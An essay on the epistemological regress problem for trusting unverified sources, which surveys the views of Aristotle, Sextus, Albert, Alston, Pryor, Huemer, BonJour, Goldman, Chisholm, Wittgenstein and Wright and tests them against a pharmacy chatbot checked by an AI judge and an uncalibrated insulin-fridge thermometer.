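# The regress problem for trust in unverified sources

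## The argument that checking must stop somewhere

The regress problem belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the reasons people have for their beliefs. The reason someone gives for a claim is itself a claim, so one can ask for a reason for it too. The chain of reasons must either stop, return to an earlier claim, or go on for ever, and each of these seems a poor way to support anything. The same problem arises for sources. A source here is anything whose output people take as evidence, such as a sense, a witness, a document, an instrument, a program or an AI model. People can use one source to check another, but then the source they used needs checking too.

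Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a pharmacy company's website how long an opened vial of insulin keeps at room temperature, and the chatbot answers 28 days. Before the answer goes out, an AI judge (a second language model that grades the output of the first) approves it. The company trusts the judge because its verdicts matched human annotators' labels on 460 of 500 old answers. Those labels depend in turn on a written guideline. The annotators were pharmacy students, and the guideline told them to count an answer as correct if it matched the manufacturer's leaflet. A product manager wrote the guideline in an afternoon, and nobody has looked at it since. The customer doesn't know the guideline exists, and nobody at the company knows whether matching the leaflet is a good test. Half the leaflets in the folder could be out of date.

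A verification chain is a series like this, in which each source after the first checks the one before it. Its end point is the source that no other source has checked, which here is the guideline. The company seems to have only three options for checking the guideline. It could have a senior pharmacist review it, and then the pharmacist would be the end point. It could ask the chatbot whether the guideline is sound, which would make the chain a loop. Or it could require every reviewer to have another reviewer, in which case the checking would never finish.

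### From Aristotle to Baron Münchhausen

Greek philosophers were arguing about this by the fourth century BCE, when Aristotle described two schools in *Posterior Analytics*. Both held that one can know something only by demonstrating it, which means deriving it from premises one already knows. One school concluded that there is no scientific knowledge. Every premise would need a demonstration from further premises, and nobody can get through an infinite series. If the series stops, its first premises lack a demonstration, and everything derived from them rests on "the mere supposition that the premisses are true". The other school thought one could demonstrate everything, because demonstrations can be circular.

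Aristotle rejected the assumption they shared and held that we know some premises without demonstration. He argued that we must know the premises we reason from and the regress has to end, so it ends in truths that need no demonstration. This is a little unsatisfying, because the first school would deny that we know those premises. His case against circular proof is more thorough. A premise has to be prior to its conclusion and better known, and nothing can be both prior and posterior to the same thing. He also points out that from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" it follows that if A, then C. In a circular proof C is just A again, so the proof shows only that if A, then A, however many steps lie in between, and anything can be proved that way.

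The best-known ancient version came some centuries later from Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), probably lived in the second or third century CE. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, which he credits to "the later Sceptics" and which another ancient writer, Diogenes Laërtius, attributed to a man named Agrippa. Two of them, discrepancy and relativity, raise the challenge. People disagree, and things appear differently to different observers, so anyone who makes a claim owes a reason for it. The modes of regress, circularity and hypothesis then block the possible replies. Sextus applies this to the senses. If someone tries to settle a dispute about a thing they perceive by appealing to another perception, that perception needs confirming too, and so on without end. If they appeal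 to thought instead, people dispute the findings of thought just as much, and using the senses to confirm those findings is arguing in a circle.

"Hypothesis" means assuming something without proof, which is how nearly all real checking ends. Sextus objects that an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right, and that even a true assumption becomes suspect when its author assumes it instead of proving it. He adds that if assuming is allowed at all, one might as well assume the disputed conclusion. These objections apply fully to the pharmacy's guideline if the only thing in its favour is that a product manager wrote it down. They have much less force against an end point supported by more than somebody's say-so. Sextus would ask what that further support is, and most of the later literature consists of attempts to answer that question.

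He wanted people to suspend judgement, neither believing nor disbelieving. Willis, in *Why Pragmatism Cannot Save Us*, holds that the followers of this school suspend judgement about the philosophical project of establishing the grounds of reason, and can keep their everyday beliefs in good faith. On this reading, suspending judgement is less ruinous for daily life than it sounds.

The modern name comes from the German philosopher Hans Albert, who in 1968 called the problem the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself and his horse out of a mire by his own hair. Havlík (2025), in *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita*, describes it as Albert's reformulation of a fundamental problem of traditional epistemology. Albert gives the familiar three outcomes, in which the chain stops, loops or never ends. He held that no procedure can deliver a certain justification,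 but he accepted this because an inquirer may stop anywhere as long as they stay ready to reopen the question. His trilemma is therefore milder than its reputation suggests, since people running something like a pharmacy chatbot don't expect certainty anyway. Sextus's version is more dangerous because it leaves a person without any reason to prefer a claim to its opposite.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

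Larkin's *The Infinite Regress Problem*, a handout for a university course, presents the argument as five claims that each look right on their own. It matches each claim with the people who reject it.

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Every justified belief rests on some further belief that is also justified. | Foundationalists who think that some beliefs owe their justification to where they come from, such as perception or memory |
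| Some beliefs are justified. | Sceptics |
| No belief can support itself. | Foundationalists who think that some beliefs are their own support |
| If *a* rests on *b*, and *b* rests on *c*, then *a* rests on *c*. | Coherentists |
| No endless chain can justify a belief. | Infinitists |

A belief is "justified" here if something makes it reasonable to hold. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs and that all the rest depend on those. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. Infinitists hold that justification requires an endless series of reasons that never repeats.

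Suppose that all five claims are true, and take some justified belief *a*. It rests on a justified belief *b*, which must be different from *a* because no belief supports itself. Belief *b* rests in turn on a justified belief *c*, which can't be *a* either, because then *a* would rest on *b* and *b* on *a*, so *a* would rest on itself. By the same reasoning, every later belief is different from all the earlier ones. The chain is therefore endless, which contradicts the last row of the table.

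The entry for coherentists is the least natural one, because few of them base their position on denying that "rests on" carries along a chain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* describes them, they reject the idea that support runs one way between single beliefs, and hold that justification belongs primarily to entire systems of belief. Roche's *A reply to Cling's "The epistemic regress problem"* sets out a simpler version, by the philosopher Andrew Cling, that avoids this awkwardness. It uses three theses: only propositions that have support can give support; a proposition has no support if support would take an endless sequence of reasons; and at least one proposition has support from another. A circle counts as endless because one can go round it forever (I have three sisters; the number of my sisters is √9; I have three sisters). If only supported propositions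 can give support, every supported proposition starts an endless sequence, either infinite or circular. By the second thesis, nothing then has support, which contradicts the third.

Cling uses an example about money to argue that only supported propositions give support. Having ten million dollars implies having at least five million, but if a person has no reason to believe they have ten million, that proposition gives them no reason to believe they have at least five million. Roche, who defends coherentism, instead rejects the thesis about endless sequences. He argues that the coherence of a person's beliefs can make one of them a reason for another, even if the person has no opinion about coherence.

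Willis argues that the regress does not depend on the word "justified". A much weaker standard, that one should not rest content with bald assertions, is enough to start it again. Someone who accepts a belief provisionally and evaluates it later needs criteria for the evaluation, and the same question applies to those criteria. An engineer who asks only whether the system works faces this problem too. If the pharmacy defends its chatbot by pointing to the low number of complaints, it is using complaints to measure whether answers are correct, and nobody has checked that measure either.

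### What follows, and what needs another premise

People draw three different conclusions from the regress: that checking ends, that the end point is unjustified, and that everything that depends on it is unjustified too.

The argument that checking ends is little more than counting, and it doesn't depend on a theory of justification. Checks take time, and people have a finite amount of it, so any set of checks actually carried out involves finitely many sources. If we start at one source and keep moving to the source that checked it, we eventually reach either a source that has no checker or one we have already visited. In the pharmacy's case there are four sources and three checks, and a fourth check that added no new source would have to close a loop.

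The count also doesn't settle whether the end point deserves trust. In *Two Types of Foundationalism*, William Alston (1976) lists four forms that a line of support can take. It may end in a belief that is justified without help from other beliefs, end in an unjustified belief, loop, or continue forever. The trilemma's "it stops" covers both of the first two. To get from "it stops" to "it stops at something unjustified", one must add the premise that trust in a source is justified only if a further source has checked it. Foundationalists deny this premise, which is the top row of the table restated for sources.

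Alston thinks the premise is tempting because people confuse being justified with showing that one is. To show something, a person has to produce a ground for it that is different from the thing itself. If the person must also be able to show that ground, and the ground of that ground, the regress has no end: "In the nature of the case it cannot be stopped." An immediately justified belief can't end it, because having a justification doesn't amount to showing it. But a person can be justified without showing anything, as long as the last belief in the line is in fact justified. Alston therefore drops the requirement that people be able to show their grounds. One can prove a theorem in logic without being able to prove that one has proved it. A reader who learned from an excellent authority that Louis IX reigned in the thirteenth century, and has since forgotten which authority it was, is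 still justified in believing it.

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, thinks that this separation goes too far. If a man insists on a surprising claim, offers reasons that plainly fail to support it, and has no reply when someone points this out, it would be outrageous for him to keep insisting. Leite concludes that being justified in a belief ordinarily means being able to defend it adequately when asked under appropriate conditions. This is a good example, and it fits the pharmacy better than the example of Louis IX does, since a company that gives medical information to strangers ought to have some answer when they question it. But meeting appropriate challenges requires far less than meeting every challenge in an endless series, so even on Leite's view, an end point is not unjustified merely because checking stopped there.

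Alston offers a compromise in which a person arguing with a reasonable doubter needs to be able to defend only those grounds that the audience really doubts. By that standard, the pharmacy need not defend the arithmetic that turns 460 out of 500 into 92 per cent, but it must defend the guideline once a pharmacist mentions the old leaflets.

Concluding that everything above an unjustified end point is also unjustified requires another premise, that only what is itself justified can justify anything else. This premise is hard to reject. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, calls its denial "garbage foundationalism" and gives the example of a man who believes that aliens have abducted every human over six feet tall. He is over six feet tall, so he infers that they have abducted him. His inference is valid, but his conclusion is as baseless as the belief it rests on. The Open Encyclopedia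 of Cognitive Science combines the premise about justification with the earlier one in a single principle, that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs. This makes it easy to miss that a person might accept one premise and reject the other.

Some philosophers hold that chains of reasons end in beliefs that are neither justified nor unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this view "positism" and traces it to Wittgenstein. The belief that no one had been to the moon was for a long time an example. Nobody felt any need to argue for it, and people took it for granted in much of their other reasoning. Positists agree with the sceptic that the end point has no justification, but deny that this makes the rest of the chain worthless. The obvious objection is that a belief is not a proper starting point just because a society habitually leaves it unquestioned. Still, the position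 is consistent, so the sceptic needs the extra premise that an unjustified end point makes the rest of the chain worthless.

"Everything resting on it" also assumes that each belief has only one adequate set of grounds. Alston pictures a branching tree, since most beliefs rest on several others, and for simplicity he sets aside beliefs with more than one adequate set of grounds. In practice, such beliefs are common. If the insulin box on the customer's table also says 28 days, the answer is still supported without the guideline.

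The regress can restart even when its end point is sound. The judge agreed with the labels on 460 old answers, but applying that record to a new answer assumes that the new one resembles the old ones, and that assumption also needs checking. Hasan traces the general form of the puzzle to Lewis Carroll in 1895. If inferring Q from P requires the further premise that P makes Q probable, then the enlarged set of premises requires another premise about what it makes probable, and so on. Hasan replies that we don't have to accept the first requirement. It may be enough to make the inference competently, or to grasp the connection directly, without a separate justified belief about it. This helps the pharmacy with the regress, but the old answers may still have been mostly about opening hours, which would make them a poor guide to answers on other subjects.

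### Unverified, unjustified, unreliable

Much confusion in this area comes from using "unverified", "unreliable" and "unjustified" interchangeably. A source is unverified if no other source has checked it. It is unreliable if its output is not usually true, whether or not anybody has noticed. Trust in a source is unjustified if nothing makes that trust reasonable.

The thermometer in the pharmacy's insulin fridge is accurate to half a degree, but nobody has ever compared it with another one, so it is reliable and unverified. The assistant who reads it every morning knows that shop-bought thermometers mostly work and has seen nothing odd about this one, so on most accounts the assistant's trust is justified. The owner then checks it against a second thermometer, which reads three degrees low, and adjusts it to match, making it unreliable even though it has now been verified. The assistant,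 who watched the check, trusts it more than before, and apparently with better grounds. A third thermometer works perfectly but lies in a box that someone labelled "faulty" by mistake. Anyone who read the label and still relied on that thermometer would be trusting a reliable source without justification.

Philosophers who think justification depends on how reliably a belief was formed would describe the adjusted thermometer differently. They would say that the assistant's trust stopped being justified when the owner turned the screw, although nothing changed from the assistant's point of view. All sides can agree that the check made matters worse.

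### How much a source's output is worth

In the arguments so far, a belief either has support or lacks it. In practice, evidence gives support in degrees. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Go back to the 500 test answers, and suppose that by the annotators' labels 400 were correct and 100 wrong. The judge approved 380 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. (It also rejected 80 wrong ones, which makes 460 agreements.) So it approves a correct answer with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.20, and the likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. The ratio multiplies the odds:

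odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Before the judge evaluates an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are 400 to 100, or 4 to 1. An approval raises them to 4 × 4.75 = 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.80 = 1/16, which lowers the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worth nothing. If a judge approved every answer without reading it, its approvals would have a ratio of exactly 1, even though it would agree with the labels on 400 of the 500 answers, or 80 per cent.

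An unverified source can supply strong evidence, because its likelihood ratio doesn't depend on whether anyone has measured it. But measuring the ratio requires knowing which answers were correct. The pharmacy calculated its 0.95 and 0.20 by comparing answers with the labels, which the students had made using the guideline.

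## Starting points accepted without checking

No other belief supports a wild guess, and the same is true of a foundationalist's starting point, so foundationalists must explain what makes some unsupported beliefs acceptable and others worthless. Classical foundationalists look for starting points that cannot be mistaken. Moderate foundationalists accept starting points that are reasonable until something counts against them. Reliabilists require only that the belief was formed in a way that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody knows that it was.

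A pharmacy assistant checks the thermometer in the insulin fridge. Unopened insulin should stay between about 2 and 8 °C, and the display shows 5, so the assistant concludes that the insulin is safe. The thermometer is accurate, but nobody has ever calibrated it by comparing its readings with known temperatures. What, if anything, makes it reasonable for the assistant to believe the reading?

### Certainty and direct acquaintance

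Descartes is the usual example of a classical foundationalist. He wanted to start from beliefs that were immune to doubt, such as the belief that he was thinking, and derive the rest from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* recounts C. I. Lewis's later argument for wanting certainty, which applies the regress to probability instead of justification. If a claim is merely probable, it is probable given some further information. If that information is merely probable too, it needs further information in turn, and Lewis thought that nothing in the series is acceptable unless the series reaches something certain. Moderate foundationalists reply that some statements may have a probability that doesn't depend on other statements.

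A belief can be certain, in one possible sense, if it must be true whenever somebody holds it, and still be held for a bad reason. "I exist" is certain in this sense, but so is every necessary truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out. Someone who accepts a difficult theorem on a whim cannot be wrong, but a whim is still a bad reason. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gives an example that doesn't depend on mathematics. A quack logician teaches a man called Humperdink that any "or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink then believes one whose seventh part is "I exist". He doesn't notice that this part makes the statement true whenever he believes it, so his only reason for believing it is the quack's terrible rule.

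Acquaintance theories, associated above all with Bertrand Russell, try to repair this by appealing to the believer's awareness. A person in pain is directly aware of the pain in a way that nobody now is of Caesar's assassination. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a belief is justified without inference if the person is acquainted with the fact, the thought that the fact obtains, and the match between them. The person is then directly aware of what makes the thought true, so a further source would add nothing.

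The problem is that people can be acquainted with very little. Most classical foundationalists exclude the past, and the present quickly becomes the past. They usually exclude physical objects too, since one can imagine having the same experience with no object there. Some of them tried to restate claims about the physical world as complicated claims about sensations, but nobody succeeded. Even inner states are less secure than they seem. David Armstrong argued that being in pain is distinct from being aware of it, so the awareness might occur without the pain, perhaps for a moment as an intense pain fades.

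The assistant in the pharmacy may be acquainted with a pattern of dark strokes on a grey background. Getting from the strokes to the temperature of the fridge takes beliefs about physical objects and about how thermometers have behaved in the past. On this account of justification, the assistant's belief about the temperature is unjustified until someone derives all those other beliefs from momentary experiences. Calibrating the thermometer wouldn't help much, because the person doing it would have only more patterns of strokes to start from. The account is not much use to a pharmacy, because it gives almost the same verdict on a calibrated thermometer and an uncalibrated one.

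### Sellars's dilemma about the given

Wilfrid Sellars doubted that experience could be a starting point. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, he criticized the idea of "the given", meaning whatever experience supposedly provides before we interpret it. He thought this idea was meant to explain how empirical knowledge could rest on knowledge that nobody inferred. His argument is hard to follow, and most people discuss a reconstruction by Laurence BonJour, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out.

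Experience fails to stop the regress, whether or not it presents the world as being a certain way. If it doesn't, it gives no reason to believe one thing about the world over another. The smell of a field of flowers may be like this for someone who has never learned what causes it. If an experience does present the world as being a certain way, it might be misleading, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two lines of equal length look unequal. The person then needs a reason to think that this particular experience is accurate, and the regress continues.

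A glass thermometer illustrates both possibilities. If the tube has no markings, nobody can read a temperature from the alcohol inside, so no reading can be wrong. Painting a scale on the tube makes readings possible, but they will be wrong if the scale is in the wrong place.

Acquaintance theorists concede that acquaintance alone justifies nothing, since an animal may be acquainted with its own pain without having any belief that could be justified or unjustified. In their view, justification requires both a thought, which can be true, and acquaintance with the fact that makes it true. Sellars's defenders answer that having the thought means applying a concept, which means comparing the present case with earlier ones, and so requires beliefs about the past after all. This answer depends on a contestable theory of what judging involves. The acquaintance theorists' reply seems to me good enough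 to escape the dilemma, though it doesn't add to the few things people are acquainted with.

Moderate foundationalists dispute a different step. They agree that experiences present the world as being a certain way and can mislead, but they deny that we therefore need a further reason each time.

### Taking things to be as they seem

In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) defends a view he calls dogmatism. If someone seems to see a light ahead, they have some justification for believing there is one, and this justification doesn't rest on their justification for anything else. They need no prior reason to think that they are awake or that their eyes work, though ordinary evidence can defeat the justification. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer (2007) extends the idea to memory, introspection and intuition. On his principle, if something seems true to a person and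 they have no reason to doubt it, they have at least some justification for believing it.

Huemer's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two ways to defeat an appearance. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, which is evidence that it isn't bent. Learning that a red light is shining on an object that looks red makes its appearance worthless as a guide to its colour, but isn't evidence that the object has some other colour.

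Much of Pryor's case is a criticism of the sceptic's argument. Barry Stroud had argued that if people must know they are awake before they can know anything about the world, they can never know they are awake. They would need some test, and to know its result they would already have to know they were awake. Pryor replies that if each of two pieces of knowledge requires the other, it follows only that a person has both or neither. To show that people have neither, the sceptic must add that the knowledge of being awake has to come first, which dogmatists deny. Pryor aims to show that the rest of us can keep what we found natural to say about perception, not to convert the sceptic. The argument doesn't appeal to perception being reliable, and Pryor thinks our experiences would give us justification however unreliable they were.

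Huemer also argues, more aggressively, that rejecting phenomenal conservatism is self-defeating. People base almost all their beliefs on what seems true to them, or on what follows from it. A belief is justified only if what it is based on can provide justification. So if appearances can't provide it, hardly anyone's beliefs are justified, including the belief that appearances can't provide it. Hasan, in *Phenomenal conservatism, classical foundationalism, and internalist justification*, argues that this fails. BonJour objects that it shows only that *some* appearances must count, so a critic can still trust intuition and introspection while distrusting the senses. Huemer replies that the critic must then identify a relevant difference between the trusted appearances and the others. That demand is fair, but much weaker than a charge of self-defeat.

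Accepting how things seem by default can look far too generous. Suppose a brain malfunction makes it just seem to somebody looking at a walnut tree that a gardener planted it on 24 April 1914. On Huemer's principle, this person has some justification for believing it if they have no evidence to the contrary. Huemer accepts this, and adds that anybody with a normal background knows that people can't see planting dates. Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks why a feeling should indicate that anything is true, and concludes that perceptual beliefs also depend on justified background beliefs that experiences of this sort match the facts.

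Another worry is that some appearances have disreputable causes. On a digital display, a 9 differs from a 5 by a single bar. An assistant who is convinced, for no good reason, that the fridge is always fine might look at a dim 9 and see a 5. Pryor and Huemer can't easily deny that this experience gives the assistant some justification, even though it comes from the prejudice it seems to confirm. Conflicting appearances raise a further problem, because each counts against the other. *The problem of mutual defeat in strong phenomenal conservatism* (2026) argues that the only way to avoid this problem is to rely on justified beliefs that don't ultimately come from appearances, and that the strong version of the view, in which all justification comes from appearances, must therefore be rejected.

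Pryor discusses a driver who glances at the fuel gauge and believes that the tank is empty. The driver may form this belief without conscious reasoning, but its justification still depends on what the driver knows about cars and gauges. By the same reasoning, if the assistant sees the fridge's display properly, it has default justification for believing that the display shows 5, but it needs something more to justify believing that the fridge is at 5 °C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about palm reading. Someone who predicts an early death from a short lifeline isn't justified unless they have a reason to think that palms are related to lifespan.

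The assistant does have such a reason, because thermometers from shops mostly work. The moderate foundationalist can therefore say that the assistant is justified, though not very strongly, and that calibration would strengthen the justification by replacing a general belief about thermometers with evidence about this one. I find this the most natural description of the case. It implies that the thermometer isn't a starting point in the philosophers' sense, because although the assistant's checking stops there, its reasons for trusting the thermometer include what it has seen and heard of others.

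### BonJour's argument against starting points

BonJour, who was a coherentist at the time, set out to show that no empirical belief can be a starting point. BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, attacks the idea that some empirical beliefs have a degree of justification that they don't owe to other empirical beliefs. Take any belief that a foundationalist offers as a starting point, and call the feature that is supposed to qualify it F. The feature might be that the belief comes from perception, or that it seems true. The argument then runs:

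1. A justified belief needs some reason that makes it likely to be true. For a supposed starting point, the reason is that it has F and that beliefs with F are likely to be true.
2. For the belief to be justified *for a particular person*, that person must possess the reason. They must believe, with justification, that the belief has F and that beliefs with F are likely to be true.
3. At least one of these two further beliefs is empirical, because nobody can establish both by pure thought.
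4. So the justification of the supposed starting point depends on another empirical belief, and it was not a starting point.

Suppose F is "comes from reading a thermometer that works". The assistant must then have a justified belief that this thermometer works. Justifying that belief would take a calibration, or at least some evidence about thermometers, and the belief that the calibration went well would need its own justifying feature.

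Nearly everyone who resists the argument resists the second step, because it demands so much. If we replace F with a long description of how well a person's beliefs fit together, the argument counts equally against coherentism, which BonJour was using it to support before he eventually became a foundationalist. *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument'* (1998) derives from it the general rule that a belief is justified only if the person justifiably believes the premises of an argument that makes that belief highly likely. Given human psychology, this rule leaves nobody with any justified beliefs.

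Huemer adds that BonJour applied the demand inconsistently. When critics asked for an argument that rational intuitions are likely to be true, BonJour replied that they were refusing to take intuition seriously as a source of justification. Someone who thinks perception justifies beliefs directly can give the same reply. It would be strange if a person needed no reason to believe that there is a light ahead, but needed one to believe that this belief is probably true.

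There is still a reason for BonJour's demand. A person who has no idea that their belief has any good feature will find it hard to tell the belief apart from a lucky hunch. Externalists accept this but say that it doesn't matter. They agree with the first step, that something must make the belief likely to be true, but they don't think the believer needs access to it.

### Reliable, whether or not anyone knows it

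The best-known externalist theory is Goldman's reliabilism. Goldman begins with ways of forming beliefs that everyone regards as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and observes that they all produce errors much of the time. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly produce truths. So Goldman proposes that the status of a belief depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. The definition has two parts:

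- If a process doesn't take other beliefs as input, and it usually produces true beliefs, then the beliefs it produces are justified.
- If a process does take other beliefs as input, the beliefs it produces are justified so long as the input beliefs are justified and the process usually turns true inputs into true outputs.

The regress ends at the first part, where a reliable process produces justified beliefs from something other than beliefs. Goldman doesn't object to calling this "foundationalism". On this theory, a person can also have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified or being able to defend it, which answers BonJour's argument. Goldman says the process needn't be perfectly reliable, but he leaves the required degree of reliability open because he thinks our ordinary idea of justification is vague about it.

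It is less clear what the process is. Suppose that 98 per cent of thermometers on the market are accurate to within a degree, that only 80 per cent of the pharmacy's cheap model are, and that this particular one always is. The assistant's process can correctly be described as reading a thermometer, reading a cheap thermometer or reading this thermometer, and its reliability is 98, 80 or 100 per cent depending on the description. Goldman admits that this is a critical problem. One suggestion is that a process should be able to take beliefs about any subject as input. This is meant to rule out "believe whatever the Pope asserts", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but still would not seem to justify anyone's beliefs. It would apparently also rule out "believe whatever this thermometer shows".

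Goldman also decides, with some hesitation, to count only what happens inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. This excludes the thermometer and leaves the assistant's habit of reading temperatures off displays. Described that broadly, the habit hardly becomes less reliable when the owner later turns the screw on one thermometer. To say that the assistant's trust lost its justification at that moment, a reliabilist has to describe it as trust in this thermometer specifically. Even so, under most descriptions of the process, trust in the uncalibrated thermometer is justified without anybody having checked it.

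Critics think this is sometimes too favourable. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, describes a clairvoyant whose beliefs most people regard as unjustified even though they are usually true. In Keith Lehrer's version, a surgeon secretly implants a device in a man called Truetemp that measures the temperature around him and makes him think of the correct figure. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. His beliefs are as reliable as the assistant's, but he seems unjustified in holding them. The main difference is that the assistant knows something about thermometers, which suggests that this knowledge was part of the assistant's justification. Huemer, in *Evidence Is Seemings*, similarly objects that reliabilism would justify a person in using a reliable method that doesn't seem reliable to them.

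Reliability may not be necessary for justification either. Suppose a demon has deceived someone all their life, and this person has had exactly the same experiences as you. Nearly all of the victim's perceptual beliefs are false, so simple reliabilism implies that those beliefs are unjustified, even though the victim reasoned as well as you did. Some externalists accept this result and would say that the victim is blameless but not justified.

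### Choosing a source

The pharmacy owner wants a second thermometer and finds two side by side in a shop, one showing 19 and the other 22. A reliabilist can correctly tell the owner that beliefs based on the reliable thermometer will be justified, but that doesn't help the owner find out which one is reliable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more philosophical version of this complaint. A person who wonders whether they have any justification for believing in God won't be satisfied to hear that their belief *might* be reliably produced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* distinguishes a "guidance model", in which justification helps people choose what to believe, from accounts that only describe how good beliefs come about. Goldman's account is of the second kind. It can be entirely correct without helping the owner decide what to trust,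 though it does identify a record of accuracy as the thing to look for.

To compile a record of a thermometer's accuracy, one needs some known temperatures, and to know temperatures one needs an accurate thermometer. A thermometer can't supply the known temperatures for its own test, though critics say that reliabilism allows something very close to this. Roderick Chisholm discussed the general difficulty in his lecture *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973), which asks what we know and how we decide whether we know it. If we had a list of things we know, we could use what they have in common as a method for deciding, but we could also use such a method to draw up the list. We appear to need each before we can get the other, and a sceptic concludes that we can have neither.

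Chisholm described two other ways to respond. Methodists begin with a method. His examples are Locke and Hume, who required knowledge to come from the senses in a certain way and rejected whatever didn't. Particularists begin with cases. They are surer that they have hands than they are of any theory about how people know such things, so they build the theory to fit the cases. Chisholm sided with the particularists, as did Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore. A method adopted before looking at any cases is arbitrary, and Hume's excluded so much that most people would sooner give up the method. Chisholm admitted that particularism begs the question against the sceptic, but held that every available response to the problem begs some question.

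For the owner, methodism might mean buying only thermometers with a laboratory certificate, and particularism might mean checking which thermometer reads 0 °C in a bowl of crushed ice and water. The ice test has the advantage that the owner can see the result, but it relies on someone having found out that melting ice is always at the same temperature, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without a thermometer. Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is largely about this puzzle. Inferring a temperature from the height of a column of liquid requires a law connecting the two, and testing that law seems to require temperatures from another source.

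In Chang's account, people began with the feeling of hot and cold. They accepted crude instruments, without numbers, because these mostly agreed with the feeling. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, and in such cases everybody eventually came to trust the instruments over the feeling. This is roughly particularism, except that judgments about particular cases can later be revised. I think it is a better response to Chisholm's problem than pure particularism or pure methodism, although it wouldn't impress a sceptic, who would ask why the feeling deserved any trust to begin with.

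### Hinges

Perhaps there is no evidence that a starting point deserves trust. In *On Certainty*, notes from the last year and a half of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that whenever people test something, they take something else for granted. A historian may check a story about Napoleon without checking whether every report of Napoleon is a forgery. A chemist may doubt the result of an experiment without doubting that the apparatus exists. Wittgenstein compared the things we take for granted to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn.

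Positists follow a common reading on which people neither know their hinges nor have justification for them. Any evidence someone could offer that they have two hands is less certain than the claim itself, so it can't add support. Doubting a hinge doesn't make an inquiry more careful, because it removes something the inquiry depended on. On this reading, the end of the regress looks less like a failure, because checking was never supposed to reach the hinges.

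But the uncalibrated thermometer isn't a hinge, because the assistant can doubt it without doubting anything else important, and can test it with ice in about ten minutes. Both in reading the thermometer and in testing it, the assistant does take for granted that objects don't change at random when nobody is looking and that the last few minutes really happened. So the view doesn't justify skipping an easy check.

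It also has trouble explaining how we could criticize other people's hinges. Wittgenstein imagined a community that consults an oracle where we would consult a physicist, and asked whether we could call them wrong without simply using our own way of thinking as a base from which to attack theirs. If hinges are only what people in fact don't doubt, it is hard to see how we could.

### Entitlement and the risk underneath

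Crispin Wright's *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004) tries to show that people have a right, which Wright calls entitlement, to rely on certain assumptions without evidence. The attitude he favors toward these assumptions is trust, which need not amount to belief. Hasan mentions Wright's position as one on which something can provide justification without itself being justified, if it has some other good standing.

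One kind of entitlement concerns the presuppositions of an inquiry. An assumption is a presupposition if doubting it would commit a person to doubting whether the inquiry was any good. Wright holds that people are entitled to a presupposition if they have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Someone who tried to justify it anyway would have to justify those further presuppositions too, and so on without end. This regress is therefore part of the argument for trust. Nobody can justify every presupposition first, so failing to do so isn't a fault.

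Accepting a starting point without checking it can also resemble a bet. Suppose a castaway is starving on an island where the only food is an unfamiliar fruit. There is no evidence that the fruit is safe, but eating it is the only chance of survival. Trusting one's basic ways of finding things out may be like this, because if they don't work, nothing else would have worked either. This is an excellent argument about what to do, but it is less clear that it bears on what is true, since the benefits of holding a belief are not, in general, evidence for it.

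The uncalibrated thermometer fails both tests. The assistant could justify trusting it using assumptions about melting ice, which are far more secure than an assumption about one cheap instrument. It also isn't the only option available. The assistant's eyesight has a better claim to be accepted without checking, because any test of it would have to rely on somebody's eyes or on another sense that is no more secure.

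Wright raises a serious objection to this whole approach, and calls it leaching. If people merely trust the assumptions at the bottom, then they run a risk there, and the risk seems to seep upwards into everything that rests on them, like damp in a wall. Some invented numbers make the objection clearer. Suppose that a working thermometer gives a correct reading 99 per cent of the time and a faulty one 10 per cent of the time, and leave aside anything that the reading itself reveals about the thermometer's condition. Then

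probability that the reading is correct = 0.99 × (probability that the thermometer works) + 0.10 × (probability that it is faulty)

If the assistant takes it for granted that the thermometer works, the result is 99 per cent. If past experience suggests that 98 per cent of thermometers work, the result is about 97 per cent. If there is no more reason to think the thermometer works than that it doesn't, the result falls to 54.5 per cent. An entitlement is by definition not evidence, so it can't raise the probability that the thermometer works. The objector asks what allows the assistant to go on as if the result were 99 per cent.

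Wright replies by distinguishing having a justification from being in a position to claim one. If the assistant's eyes work and the assistant uses them properly, the assistant acquires ordinary evidence about the display, even without evidence about the eyes. The sceptic instead threatens the assistant's right to claim that the evidence is good. Wright concedes that anyone who makes such a claim has to rely on something they have only taken on trust, and that they should admit this when they reflect on their position.

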